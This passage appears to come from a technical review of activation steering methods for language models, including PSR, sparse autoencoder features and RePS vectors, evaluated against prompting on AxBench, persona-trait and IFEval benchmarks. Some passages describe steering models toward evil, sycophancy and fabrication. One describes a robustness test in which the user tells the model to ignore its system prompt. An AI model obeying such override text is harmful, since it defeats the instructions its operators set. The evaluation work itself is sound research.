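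The all-layer PSR closely copies the prompt's effect on activations. From layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onward, its activations for sycophancy are closer to the prompted ones than those from a paraphrase of the prompt. But this doesn't mean its vectors show how the prompt works. The all-layer constant vectors produce similar activations, even though they point in quite different directions from PSR's vectors at the same layers. Training adjusts all the layers together, so each vector also depends on the others. To study a prompt's effect at one layer, Heyman and Vandeputte recommend replacing the prompt at that layer alone and keeping it for the rest.

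### More of the concept, less of the question

All-layer PSR scores higher than the prompt on only one of the judge's three ratings, the concept score. All the trained methods below edit every layer and match activations.

| Model and method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompt | 0.719 | 1.760 | 1.072 | 0.720 |
| 2B, constant | 1.016 | 1.281 | 1.022 | 0.783 |
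| 2B, PSR | 1.064 | 1.427 | 1.042 | 0.871 |
| 9B, prompt | 1.055 | 1.858 | 1.132 | 1.054 |
| 9B, constant | 1.260 | 1.550 | 1.044 | 1.053 |
| 9B, PSR | 1.202 | 1.743 | 1.096 | 1.120 |

On the small model, PSR scores 0.345 higher than the prompt on the concept and 0.333 lower on the instruction. Although these differences are almost equal, the steering score rises because the harmonic mean gives most weight to the lowest rating, which for the prompt was the concept. Someone who mainly wants the question answered would prefer the prompt. On the large model, the differences are smaller and slightly more favourable to PSR, with a gain of 0.147 on the concept and a loss of 0.115 on the instruction.

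On Gemma-2-9B, the constant vector is rated higher than PSR for including the concept but lower for sticking to the question. The gate, which leaves some tokens unsteered, therefore seems to help the model stay on topic. The single-layer versions on that model show the same pattern, but the two differences cancel out, giving scores of 0.903 and 0.900.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) independently tested both versions of PSR and 21 other methods. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 to generate new training answers and new steering prompts, limited every method to 128 tokens per answer, and chose one steering factor per method instead of one per concept. The scores below are improvements over the unsteered model on 50 concepts, excluding code and mathematics.

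| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.844 | 1.028 |
| All-layer PSR | 0.947 | 1.180 |
| Single-layer PSR | 0.321 | 0.935 |
| HyperSteer | 0.584 | 0.913 |
| RePS vector | 0.633 | 0.879 |
| FLAS | 0.615 | 0.854 |

All-layer PSR beats the prompt on both models here too, and no other activation steering method in the comparison does so on Gemma-2-9B. LoReFT also beats the prompt on Gemma-2-2B, with a score of 0.877. FLAS scores far below its own published results. Yang and colleagues chose the steering factor using the full set of English test instructions, which slightly favors the steering methods, but using one factor for all concepts is stricter than AxBench's separate search for each. When the instructions are in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, PSR keeps 92% of its improvement on Gemma-2-2B and 96% on Gemma-2-9B, while FLAS keeps 43% and 70%.

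PSR also makes responses less relevant to the instruction. On Gemma-2-2B, it lowers the instruction rating by 0.484, compared with 0.111 for the prompt. On Gemma-2-9B, the losses are 0.198 and 0.038. Yang and colleagues averaged eleven measures of side effects, including relevance, fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. At the chosen factor, PSR worsened these measures by an average of 11% of their range on Gemma-2-2B and 12% on Gemma-2-9B. No activation steering method added more of the concept than the prompt did without also worsening this average more.

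### Personality traits

Most of AxBench's concepts are topics for the model to mention. The second benchmark, Persona Vectors, tests whether a method can change the model's character. Heyman and Vandeputte tuned their settings on apathy and humour, then tested three other traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up.

For each trait, they combined five instructions that ask for it with 20 training questions and sampled ten answers per combination, or 1,000 in all. They discarded answers that a judge found incoherent or lacking the trait. To compare methods fairly, they adjusted each steering factor until the answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then compared how strongly the answers showed the trait on a scale from 0 to 100. All the methods in the table except difference-in-means match activations.

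| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| All layers, PSR | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| All layers, constant | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| One layer, PSR | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| One layer, constant | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, difference-in-means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |

All-layer PSR scores higher than the prompt on all three models, but its lead on the two Llama models is about one point or less, which is weak evidence with only three traits. The 12.3-point lead on Qwen is more convincing, and the constant vector leads the prompt by nearly as much there.

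At a single layer, the gate helps much more than it did on AxBench, adding 9 to 25 points. Single-layer PSR still falls well short of the prompt at equal coherence. It reaches 91.1, 98.8 and 83.3 if coherence is allowed to drop to 80 out of 100, but those scores can't be fairly compared with the prompt's because PSR's answers are less coherent.

Traits like these may also suit activation steering particularly well. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering vectors scored 90.8 on personality traits with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 87.9 for prompting. On imitating public figures, the vectors scored 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. A single direction apparently cannot draw on everything the model knows about a person the way a name in a prompt can. Heyman and Vandeputte did not test PSR on such roles.

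### Format instructions

The third benchmark uses instructions from IFEval, such as answering without commas, wrapping the answer in quotation marks or writing in JSON, a structured data format. A script, not a language model, checks whether each answer complies. In the "prompt" condition, the user's message contains the format instruction. The steered model doesn't see the instruction, so only the edit can make it comply. The figures are percentages of answers that comply, averaged over 12 types of instruction.

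| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| All-layer PSR, matching outputs | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| All-layer PSR, matching activations | 48.8 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 71.3 |
| One-layer PSR, matching outputs | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Prompt plus one-layer PSR | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

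The prompt has a clear lead only on Gemma-2-9B, where the model complies in 85.7% of cases with the prompt and 71.9% with the best steering method. That method also produces less coherent answers, which score 82.3 for coherence against the prompt's 94.8. With the version that matches activations, compliance is almost as high, at 71.3%, and coherence is 95.1. On the other three models, the prompt and all-layer PSR are within four points of each other. When Heyman and Vandeputte reran an earlier difference-in-means steering method designed for these instructions, the models complied in only 20% to 39% of cases.

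Five of the 12 types contain a detail that a single edit cannot supply. For example, a PSR module trained on "include several sections" receives no information about whether the user wanted two or three, because the message no longer includes the number. With those types removed, the all-layer PSR version that matches outputs beats the prompt on three of the four models. On Phi-3-mini, it scores 78.8% and the prompt scores 67.6%. On Gemma-2-9B, the prompt still leads with 85.4%, compared with 78.7% for the best PSR version.

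Even for instructions without such details, training to match activations barely reduced the loss for several instruction types. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that one direction per layer cannot reproduce the prompt's effect in those cases, and they suggest trying edits with several directions. Training on outputs partly avoids this problem because the edit can reach the right answer in a different way from the prompt.

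### Using the prompt and the edit together

The last row of the table shows the results of combining single-layer PSR with the instruction in the message. This raises compliance by 7 points on Gemma-2-9B and by 16 to 24 points on the other models. The prompt can supply the details, such as the number of sections, while the edit makes the model less likely to ignore the instruction. Coherence falls by 6 points on Mistral, by 2 to 4 on Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B, and by almost nothing on Gemma-2-9B.

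Heyman and Vandeputte found that adding nearly any of the steering methods they tested to the prompt, not just PSR, worked better than the prompt alone. This included constant vectors that achieved almost nothing by themselves. With a single-layer constant vector trained on outputs, Gemma-2-9B complied in 13.4% of cases without the instruction, but adding the vector to the prompt raised compliance from 85.7% to 91.5%. The one exception was the all-layer constant vector trained on outputs, which lowered compliance on Gemma-2-9B by about a percentage point.

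*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar results on a different kind of task. It tried to move models' values toward those that people in particular countries report in the World Values Survey. For all three models, prompting and steering together came closer to the survey results, on average, than either did alone. On Gemma, the prompt mainly strengthened the vector's effect, while on Qwen it also changed the direction of the shift. Llama's values shifted very little.

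Heyman and Vandeputte report results for combining PSR with a prompt only on IFEval. On AxBench, adding a prompt might well raise the concept score, but PSR alone already lowers relevance somewhat, and the prompt could lower it further.

### How a copy can beat the original

Heyman and Vandeputte explain in their lay summary for ICML that PSR can in principle do better on average than the prompting it imitates, because it learns only from the cases in which prompting succeeds. If a prompt produces sycophancy in seven answers out of ten, the filter removes the other three from the training data.

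On AxBench, a stronger language model wrote the example answers, and Gemma only processes them with the steering prompt in front. By the halfway point, such an answer usually already contains the concept, so PSR copies activations from a model that is partway through a successful answer. When Gemma-2-2B has to write the answer itself, it often fails to include the concept. This would help explain why PSR's lead is larger on the small model, where the prompt fails more often.

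The example answers may also explain the loss of relevance. Yang and colleagues reprint AxBench's template for generating them, which includes an instruction to relate the response to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". But better answers can't be the whole explanation, because the versions that match outputs learned from the same answers and all scored well below the prompt on Gemma-2-9B.

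Another likely reason for PSR's lead is the steering factor. A factor of 1 reproduces the strength that the module learned from the prompt, and a larger one exaggerates it. A written prompt has no simple way to do this. In Yang and colleagues' tests, all-layer PSR did best at a factor of 2 on Gemma-2-2B and 2.5 on Gemma-2-9B. On IFEval, Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the factor at 1, and none of the versions that match activations beat the prompt on any of the four models. The limits of a single direction could also explain that result. Reporting AxBench scores at a factor of 1 would test the steering factor's role directly. If PSR then only tied with the prompt, its lead would come from strengthening the prompt's effect rather than from copying it more faithfully.

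## Sparse autoencoder features and the choice of which concepts to test

The methods covered so far learn from texts about the concepts they steer toward. A sparse autoencoder finds its features without labelled examples, and each feature's label describes only what the feature detects. Adding the feature's direction often doesn't make the model write about what the label describes. The features scored only 0.191 and 0.140 on the two Gemma-2-9B subsets.

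Two groups have argued that a poor choice of features partly explains the low scores. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, raised the scores to 0.546 and 0.470 by leaving out features that barely affect the model's output. Jørgensen and Hansen came close to LoRA's score with features they labelled themselves. Neither group beat prompting. Both changed the set of concepts, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

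### Detecting a concept and producing it

Arad and colleagues distinguish input features from output features. One input feature they amplified is active on the word "primary". Amplifying it at low and medium strengths had no visible effect on the topic, and at high strength the model repeated "school" over and over, as if continuing the phrase "primary school". With an output feature for hair, a moderate strength was enough to make the model describe a girl in a crowd and her messy hair. Few features are strongly both types, and in the Gemma-2 models, input features dominate the first half of the layers and output features the last third.

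*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared what activates a feature with what the feature promotes. Among the 215 Gemma-2-2B features with reliable descriptions of both, the two matched for only 29.3%. Another 63.7% promoted something related to what activated them. For example, a feature active on text about tourism made the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai more probable. The paper found no connection for the remaining 7%, including a feature that is active on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

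### How the output score works

The output score estimates whether a feature can change what the model writes, before anyone generates or judges a steered answer. The calculation has three steps:

1. Multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activation into scores for the next token, and keep the 20 tokens that score highest. This technique is known as the logit lens.
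2. Give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and record the rank and probability of those 20 tokens as the next word.
3. Do the same with the feature strongly amplified, at a steering factor of 10, and compare.

The comparison uses only the best-placed of the 20 tokens in each run:

P = (1 − r / V) · p

output score = P(feature amplified) − P(feature not amplified)

Here r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, about 256,000 for Gemma-2. If amplifying the hair feature moves "hair" to second place with a probability of 0.3, the bracket is 0.99999 and P is 0.3. Without amplification, "hair" is very unlikely after "In my experience," and P is almost zero, so the output score is also about 0.3. For any token near the top of the ranking, the rank hardly affects the score, which is roughly the probability of one word.

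The calculation takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics card and needs no examples of the concept. It also doesn't use the feature's label, so the tourism feature could get a high output score for promoting "Malibu", even though that might not satisfy a user who wanted tourism in general. One probable word is enough for a high score, so the measure probably favours concepts that one word can express, such as hair, over concepts such as a code formatting style.

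### The scores after filtering

Arad and colleagues took the AxBench concepts for Gemma-2-9B, dropped those whose features had low output scores, and averaged the steering scores of the rest.

| Concepts kept | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
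| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, all concepts (2025) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompt, all concepts (2025) | 1.075 | 1.072 |

At the strictest threshold, the layer 20 score is nearly three times the original 0.191. Arad and colleagues report it as 90.7% of the best result for a representation-based method, but that percentage is relative to LoRA's 0.602. Relative to ReFT-r1's higher score of 0.630, it is 86.7%. At layer 31, the filtered features rank first among the activation steering methods in the original comparison, excluding LoReFT. However, ReFT-r1 was unusually weak at that layer, and the RePS vector has since reached 0.624 there.

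The filtered features reach 51% of the prompt's score at layer 20 and 44% at layer 31. This comparison favors the features, because the prompt's average covers all 500 concepts, including those the filter removed.

In the first row of the table, the score for unfiltered features at layer 31 rises from 0.140 in the original paper to 0.387 in the new run, which is three quarters of the total improvement. Filtering added the remaining 0.083. At layer 20, most of the improvement came from filtering, which added 0.253, while the new run added 0.102.

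Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores are higher because they drew different instructions, or because judges are unstable. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of gpt-4o-mini. They also matched the test instructions to the type of concept, which AxBench did only for training. For example, an answer to a maths problem may contain a mathematics concept without any steering.

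A third difference is that they averaged each of the three ratings over the five answers for each concept before taking the harmonic mean. Jafari and colleagues apparently used the same order with MetaSteer. Compared with AxBench's reverse order, this can raise a score but never lower it.

Arad and colleagues chose each steering factor without the judge, a change that probably lowered the features' scores. Their rule divides the number of concept-related tokens in the text by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. When Liu and colleagues tried this rule on Gemma-2-2B, it gave a score of 0.105, compared with 0.140 for AxBench's usual factor selection on the same answers.

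### Dropping the concepts a method handles badly

Filtering out the concepts a method handles badly raises its average score even if no answer gets better. For example, if a hypothetical benchmark had ten concepts and the autoencoder's features worked for only two of them, dropping the other eight would raise the average.

| Concepts | Autoencoder | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two with a good feature | 0.80 | 1.30 |
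| Eight with a poor feature | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Average of all ten | 0.24 | 1.06 |
| Average after dropping the eight | 0.80 | 1.30 |

On the two concepts that remain, the autoencoder's average more than triples, from 0.24 to 0.80. The prompt also does better on these two, averaging 1.30, so the shortfall is 0.50. A table that compared the autoencoder's new 0.80 with the prompt's old 1.06 would make the shortfall appear to have shrunk from 0.82 to 0.26.

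Arad and colleagues compare their filtered scores with the old averages but don't give the number of AxBench concepts left at each threshold. In a separate test on features from every layer of both models, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features, so 0.1 must have removed more, although the share could be different at layers 20 and 31. Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* also ranks steering methods, and places the filtered autoencoder fifth with an average of 0.508, just behind ReFT-r1. According to the heading, all the scores are based on 500 concepts, which can't be right for the filtered autoencoder because filtering removes some of them. For the same reason, the share of the gap it closed can't be calculated.

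Filtering is legitimate if the user can choose the feature. A researcher studying how features affect text can pick any of the thousands in the autoencoder, and the output score indicates in advance which ones are worth trying. The score doesn't depend on the judge's ratings, so filtering by it doesn't select features based on their test results.

Dropping concepts from the test is no longer legitimate when the concept is given. Someone who needs the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer cannot use a feature for hair instead, however well it steers, and a prompt can be written for every concept on the list. A fair comparison would therefore either score prompting on the same reduced list or count the dropped concepts as failures.

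The output score might still help with a given concept. Because of feature splitting, a user could often find several features related to the bridge and choose the one with the highest output score. Wu, Arora and colleagues tried something similar in the original benchmark, but they chose the feature that best *detected* each concept, and the scores stayed at 0.186 and 0.143. Repeating that experiment with the output score, on all 500 concepts, would better test whether the right features are good for steering.

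### Retests and a rival filter

Liu and colleagues applied the output score to 500 concepts for Gemma-2-2B at layer 20, using AxBench's own code, judge and factor selection. They plotted the average steering score against coverage, the share of concepts kept. Filtering by the output score gave no gain. They also tested their own filter, in which a language model reads descriptions of what activates each feature and what the feature promotes. Its area under the curve was 23.2% above the unfiltered baseline and 30.5% above the output score, which implies that filtering by the output score was about 6% worse than not filtering.

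This means the filter may not transfer to other set-ups, but it doesn't refute the result on Gemma-2-9B, as Liu and colleagues themselves point out, because the model size, judge, instructions and method of choosing factors all differ. Even the better filter would raise the unfiltered score of 0.140 to only about 0.17 on average over the curve, while the prompt scores 0.731 on this subset.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain from another filter. They amplify a feature and measure how much the model's confidence in its most probable next tokens changes, in either direction. Features with large changes steered 52.52% better than those chosen by the output score. However, they sort the features into tiers, test how well each tier steers, and keep the best one for each autoencoder, so the result probably includes some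 luck, for the same reason that oracle scores do.

Their other finding, that clear labels are a weak guide to which features will steer, is more useful here. They trained 90 autoencoders on three models and compared how understandable the features were likely to be to people, as estimated by a language model's tests, with how well the features steered. The rank correlation was 0.298, which means the more interpretable autoencoder also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

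### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen keep the autoencoder but replace the labels with the tags that people attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They chose 11 forums, including cooking, law, physics and sports, and worked with layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B.

For every feature, they calculate the share of tokens in each post on which the feature is active. If this share exceeds a threshold, the feature "predicts" the tag, and they compare its predictions with the real tags:

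match = 2TP / (2TP + c · FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts that the feature correctly identifies, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of tagged posts it misses. With c = 1, this is the ordinary F1 score. Jørgensen and Hansen set c according to how common the tag is, so that they can compare rare tags with frequent ones, and their settings penalize false alarms heavily. If 50 out of 5,000 posts have the tag "baseball", c is about 10. A feature that finds 40 of them and raises 10 false alarms has an F1 score of 0.8 but a match of 0.42.

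The next step is to discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and to keep the 50 best matches. The resulting concepts are mostly plain topics, such as China, alcohol and dinosaurs. AxBench's labels are often much more awkward, such as "numerical references or identifiers".

To steer, they hold the feature's activation at a fixed value α on every token:

h ← h + (α − z) · w

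Here z is the feature's current activation and w is its direction. Jørgensen and Hansen test each feature-label pair on 20 Alpaca-Eval instructions with 20 possible values of α, so the model writes 400 answers per pair. They choose α separately for each pair and present this as a change from AxBench, but AxBench also selects a factor for each concept.

They choose α by cross-validation, so it is never scored on the instructions used to choose it. They divide the 20 instructions into four groups, choose α on three and score the fourth, and repeat until every group has been scored. They do this for ten different divisions and average the results. This is as fair as AxBench's split and more reliable, since each choice of α rests on 15 answers instead of five. The score for prompting is the average over the same 20 instructions.

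In a milder kind of tuning, Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted the labelling procedure's settings by hand to improve the concept ratings, using seven of the forums at layer 32. They did not use layer 17 or the other four forums for this, so those provide a cleaner test.

### Which baselines the features beat

On several forums, the features score about as high as LoRA did in the original AxBench results (0.602 at layer 20). That is well above difference-in-means (0.322) and the earlier autoencoder results, so the title's claim that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines is true of some baselines. However, Jørgensen and Hansen state that their features are still not fully competitive with prompting.

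Even the tie with LoRA is uncertain, because LoRA's score was copied from AxBench, where it was tested on the awkward labels. Prompting was tested on both kinds of label, and it scored clearly higher on the Stack Exchange labels than on 100 random labels from Neuronpedia. The new concepts are therefore probably easier for any method, and LoRA might well score higher on them too.

Easier labels are only part of the explanation, though. In one comparison, Jørgensen and Hansen restored the original Neuronpedia labels to their selected features, which still steered better than random ones. Most of that advantage remained without the output score. Matching features to human tags therefore seems to find features that steer well, even though it uses only what activates them. This is surprising given the results on input and output features. One possible reason is that the tags are broad topics,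 so the words that activate a feature and the words it promotes are likely to overlap.

The features nearly match prompting on the concept rating, so most of the remaining shortfall must come from answers that ignore the question or read badly. When a user asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model with the China feature amplified wrote a guide to Beijing. The judge gave it 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, which made the steering score 0. With the alcohol feature amplified, the model answered a request for the French for "good evening" with "Bonsoir" and a warning to drink responsibly, which earned 1.5. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products. They also tried Llama-3.1-8B with a public set of autoencoders but could not steer it well.

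## How far the ranking depends on the judge and on small margins

On Gemma-2-9B, HyperSteer leads prompting by 0.016 on concepts it trained on, and all-layer PSR leads by 0.045. Leads this small could come from the judge's preferences, the choice of concepts or luck. HyperSteer's lead is too small to count as evidence. PSR's lead is borderline on the 9B model, but on Gemma-2-2B it is unlikely to be due to chance. The judge's influence is harder to rule out because no second judge rated the same answers for any of these rankings.

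### What the judge sees

Stanford NLP gets the three ratings from separate requests to gpt-4o-mini, giving it different material each time and asking for a short explanation before each rating.

| Score | Judge receives | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Concept description and answer | Absent | Present, but minimally or awkwardly | Worked in fully and naturally |
| Instruction | Question and answer | Unrelated | Minimally or indirectly related | Clearly related |
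| Fluency | Answer only | Incomprehensible or repetitive | Noticeable errors or awkward phrasing | Almost perfect |

The instruction score is more lenient than its name suggests, because the judge rates how closely the answer's topic matches the question, regardless of "grammar, coherence, or informativeness". An answer to the Python question that discusses lists without reversing one could therefore score 2. The judge also disregards logic when rating the concept, so a useless answer can get full marks on all three scores.

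Stanford NLP also tried a single overall rating, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. The group included a fluency score because a model could otherwise score well by producing disconnected words about the concept and the question.

The ratings change sensibly with steering strength. A larger steering factor lowered the instruction score for every method. As the factor grew, the concept score mostly kept rising at the later layers but rose and then fell at the earlier ones.

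One of the published sample ratings looks wrong, though. A model steered toward enjoyable experiences was asked to explain natural selection, but it wrote about sunshine, laughter and picnics and didn't discuss evolution. Stanford NLP presents this as a fluent but irrelevant answer, yet its ratings are 0 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency. The sample before it has the same three ratings, so this is probably a copying error. The steering score would be zero either way.

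### Agreement with people

According to Yang and colleagues, AxBench's developers asked five people to rate 30 steered answers each, produced by six methods on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20. The judge's ratings correlated with the people's ratings (0.58) about as well as the people's ratings correlated with each other (0.57).

Neither figure is high. The square of 0.58 is 0.34, so the judge's ratings account for about a third of the variation in one person's ratings. Some of the rest is the person's own inconsistency, which a standard correction can remove if everyone's errors are independent:

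correlation with a consensus of many people = 0.58 / √0.57 ≈ 0.77

On the same assumption, one person's ratings would correlate at √0.57, or about 0.75, with that consensus. But with only 30 answers, a correlation of 0.58 for a single rater has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.28 to 0.78.

The judge's random mistakes mostly cancel out over 2,500 answers, but a consistent bias toward one method's style does not. Each person rated 30 answers across six methods, or about five per method. That is far too few to show whether the judge overrates one method by 0.05, which would be enough to produce PSR's lead on the 9B model.

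Small changes to the judge's instructions could matter too. Yang and colleagues use the same judge model, but their version of the concept prompt assigns a 1 when the concept is "not obvious or directly demonstrated", whereas AxBench's assigns a 1 for an awkward mention. A clumsy but unmistakable remark about the bridge would probably get a 1 under AxBench's wording and could get a 2 under theirs, so the concept scores aren't directly comparable.

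### The same model as writer and judge

In AxBench, gpt-4o-mini writes the positive training examples and then grades the steered answers. A label such as "numerical references or identifiers" can mean many things, and a method trained on gpt-4o-mini's examples learns that model's interpretation, which the judge is likely to share. The judge may also give higher scores to prose that resembles its own. That could favor trained methods over prompting, because a prompted Gemma model receives an instruction from a language model but writes the answer in its own style.

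Both effects would favour trained methods over prompting, so they can't explain why prompting won the original comparison. They do cast doubt on narrow wins by methods trained on gpt-4o-mini's answers.

Yang and colleagues' tests address half of this concern, because they used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write the training answers and kept gpt-4o-mini as the judge. All-layer PSR still beat the prompt by 0.102 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.152 on Gemma-2-9B, so its lead doesn't seem to depend on using the same model to write the training answers and judge the results.

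The other half of the test would keep the answers and change the judge. The closest experiment is the autoencoder study by Arad and colleagues, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. Their unfiltered features scored 0.247 higher at layer 31 than AxBench's, but the judge was only one of several changes. If the judge caused even a fifth of that increase, its effect would be larger than PSR's lead on the 9B model. A more generous judge might still leave the ranking unchanged, if it raised every method's score equally.

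A few results rely less on the judge. On IFEval, where a script checks the format of each answer, the prompt clearly beat PSR on Gemma-2-9B and roughly tied with it on the other models. For the RePS vectors, Wu and colleagues used scripts to check 20 simple rules like "include a telephone number in your response". They tried to suppress the behaviour while the user told the model to ignore its system prompt. On Gemma-3-27B, the RePS vector scored 0.734, compared with 0.275 for a system prompt placed before the user's message and 0.135 for one placed after it. The vector's resistance to being overridden therefore probably doesn't come from the judge's scoring, although a language model still rated the instruction and fluency parts of these scores. This test doesn't measure which method is best at adding a concept.

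### Choosing the factor by the judge's ratings

AxBench's split of the test instructions guards against luck in choosing the steering factor, but not against the judge's preferences. If the judge overrates answers that repeat the concept, AxBench will select a high factor, and the judge will then overrate the test answers too.

The results for learned factors suggest that fitting the factor to the judge adds little for good vectors. Bao and colleagues trained the factor along with the vector, so the judge played no part in choosing it for each concept. Their preference-trained full-sequence vectors still scored about as high as RePS vectors whose factors were chosen using the judge's scores.

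PSR's lead doesn't depend on searching for a separate factor for each concept either, since it also outscored the prompt when Yang and colleagues used one factor for all concepts. But they chose that factor using the judge's ratings, so a general bias in those ratings could still have influenced PSR's lead.

### Answers cut off after 128 tokens

For the Gemma-2 models, AxBench stops each answer after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Many of its published samples end mid-sentence. A vector that acts on every token might make the model repeat itself or become incoherent after that point, and the judge's score would not reflect it.

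The length limit can also hide successes, since a prompted model might explain the Python code first and mention the bridge only after the cut-off. AxBench's training texts average about 100 tokens, so trained methods learn from examples that mostly fit within the limit, while nothing leads a prompted model to finish within it. This would fit with the finding that prompting scores higher when answers can be longer.

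The evidence is mixed on which effect is larger. The RePS vector kept about the same share of the prompt's score on the Gemma-3 models, where answers could run to 768 tokens, as on Gemma-2-9B, so its performance evidently doesn't drop sharply after the first 100 words. But Wu and colleagues had also augmented the Gemma-3 dataset to make the steering score better calibrated, so answer length wasn't the only change.

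The maths test by Bao and colleagues allowed answers of up to 512 tokens. The prompt's lead over a full-sequence vector on Gemma-2-9B was 0.587 on that test, compared with 0.189 on AxBench. The test also had much longer inputs, which may matter more than answer length. Generating long answers once and scoring them at both 128 and 768 tokens would separate the two effects.

### How large a lead has to be

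Even a perfect judge would leave some uncertainty, because a different sample of concepts would give different averages. The standard error of a lead measures how much it would typically move from sample to sample:

standard error = √((s₁² + s₂² − 2ρ · s₁ · s₂) / n)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores across concepts, n is the number of concepts, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the same concepts are hard for both methods, ρ is positive and the standard error is smaller.

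If both standard deviations are 0.36, which is about what Bao and colleagues found for RePS on Gemma-2-9B, and ρ is 0, the standard error with 500 concepts is √(2 × 0.36² / 500), or 0.023. A 95% confidence interval then extends about 0.045 on either side of the lead. The interval for FLAS would be wider because its score covers only 100 concepts.

| Lead over the prompt | Size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
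| HyperSteer, 2B, held-in | 0.011 | −0.034 to 0.056 |
| HyperSteer, 9B, held-in | 0.016 | −0.029 to 0.061 |
| FLAS, 9B, held-out | 0.022 | −0.055 to 0.099 |
| All-layer PSR, 9B | 0.045 | 0.000 to 0.090 |
| PrOSV, 2B, layer 10 | 0.105 | 0.060 to 0.150 |
| All-layer PSR, 2B | 0.140 | 0.095 to 0.185 |

PSR's lead on the 9B model is almost exactly two standard errors, so whether it can be distinguished from noise depends on the assumptions. With a standard deviation of 0.45, the lead would be only 1.6 standard errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between the methods, which seems plausible, it would be 2.8. Heyman and Vandeputte's own run of the prompt scored 1.054, which makes the lead 0.066, or 2.9 standard errors even with no correlation. PSR is therefore probably ahead on this model by AxBench's measure.

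HyperSteer's leads over the prompt are no larger than the variation in the prompt's own score. The prompt's score rose by 0.031 on Gemma-2-2B and by 0.016 on Gemma-2-9B when Sun and colleagues moved from the held-in concepts to the held-out ones. HyperSteer's lead is about a third of that rise on the smaller model and equal to it on the larger one. Even on the same list of concepts, three runs of the prompt on Gemma-2-9B scored 1.054, 1.075 and 1.079, a range wider than HyperSteer's lead on that model.

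Published results rarely include the figures needed to test properly whether two methods differ. For concept detection, Stanford NLP reports which differences pass a paired significance test, comparing two methods concept by concept, but its main steering results give only averages and win rates against the sparse autoencoder. On Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, those win rates were 97.6% for the prompt and 83.6% for ReFT-r1, with ties counting as half a win. Win rates against the prompt would be more useful now that several methods score close to it.

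Yang and colleagues give confidence intervals, calculated by resampling the concepts 5,000 times. The intervals leave out randomness in training, generating answers and judging them. They measured the effect of the choice of training examples separately, by training each method on five different sets of 24 examples per concept. For all-layer PSR on Gemma-2-2B, the gain on a single concept had a standard deviation of 0.119 across these sets. If this variation is independent between concepts, it gives an average over 500 concepts a standard deviation of only about 0.005, so the choice of training examples is a minor source of error in the main comparison.

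Leads measured on fewer concepts are less certain. With 50 concepts and the table's assumptions, the standard error is 0.072, so PSR's leads of 0.102 and 0.152 in the tests by Yang and colleagues are 1.4 and 2.1 standard errors. Each lead is weak evidence alone, but PSR also led in the original results.

### What the steering score leaves out

PSR's win also depends on combining the three ratings by their harmonic mean. PSR rates higher than the prompt on the concept but lower on relevance, and a plain average of the published ratings puts the two methods nearly level. The prompt averages 1.348 and PSR 1.347 on Gemma-2-9B, and they average 1.184 and 1.178 on Gemma-2-2B. A plain average is a poor measure of steering, since a perfect answer without the concept would still score 1.33. But other reasonable formulas could put either method first.

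A broader test has to look beyond these three ratings. *SteerScope*, the suite that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, has 15 measures. One is the concept score, 11 cover side effects, and the other three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on training data. These are the side effects it tests:

| Side effect | Test | Scored by |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance and fluency | AxBench-style questions | gpt-4o-mini |
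| General knowledge | MMLU | Answer key |
| Language understanding | SuperGLUE, eight tasks | Answer key |
| Mathematics | Easiest level of MATH | Exact answer |
| Format instructions | IFEval | Script |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Answer key |
| Social bias, with and without enough context to answer | BBQ | Formula applied to the choices |
| Unsafe answers and needless refusals | JailbreakBench | Llama-3.1-8B |

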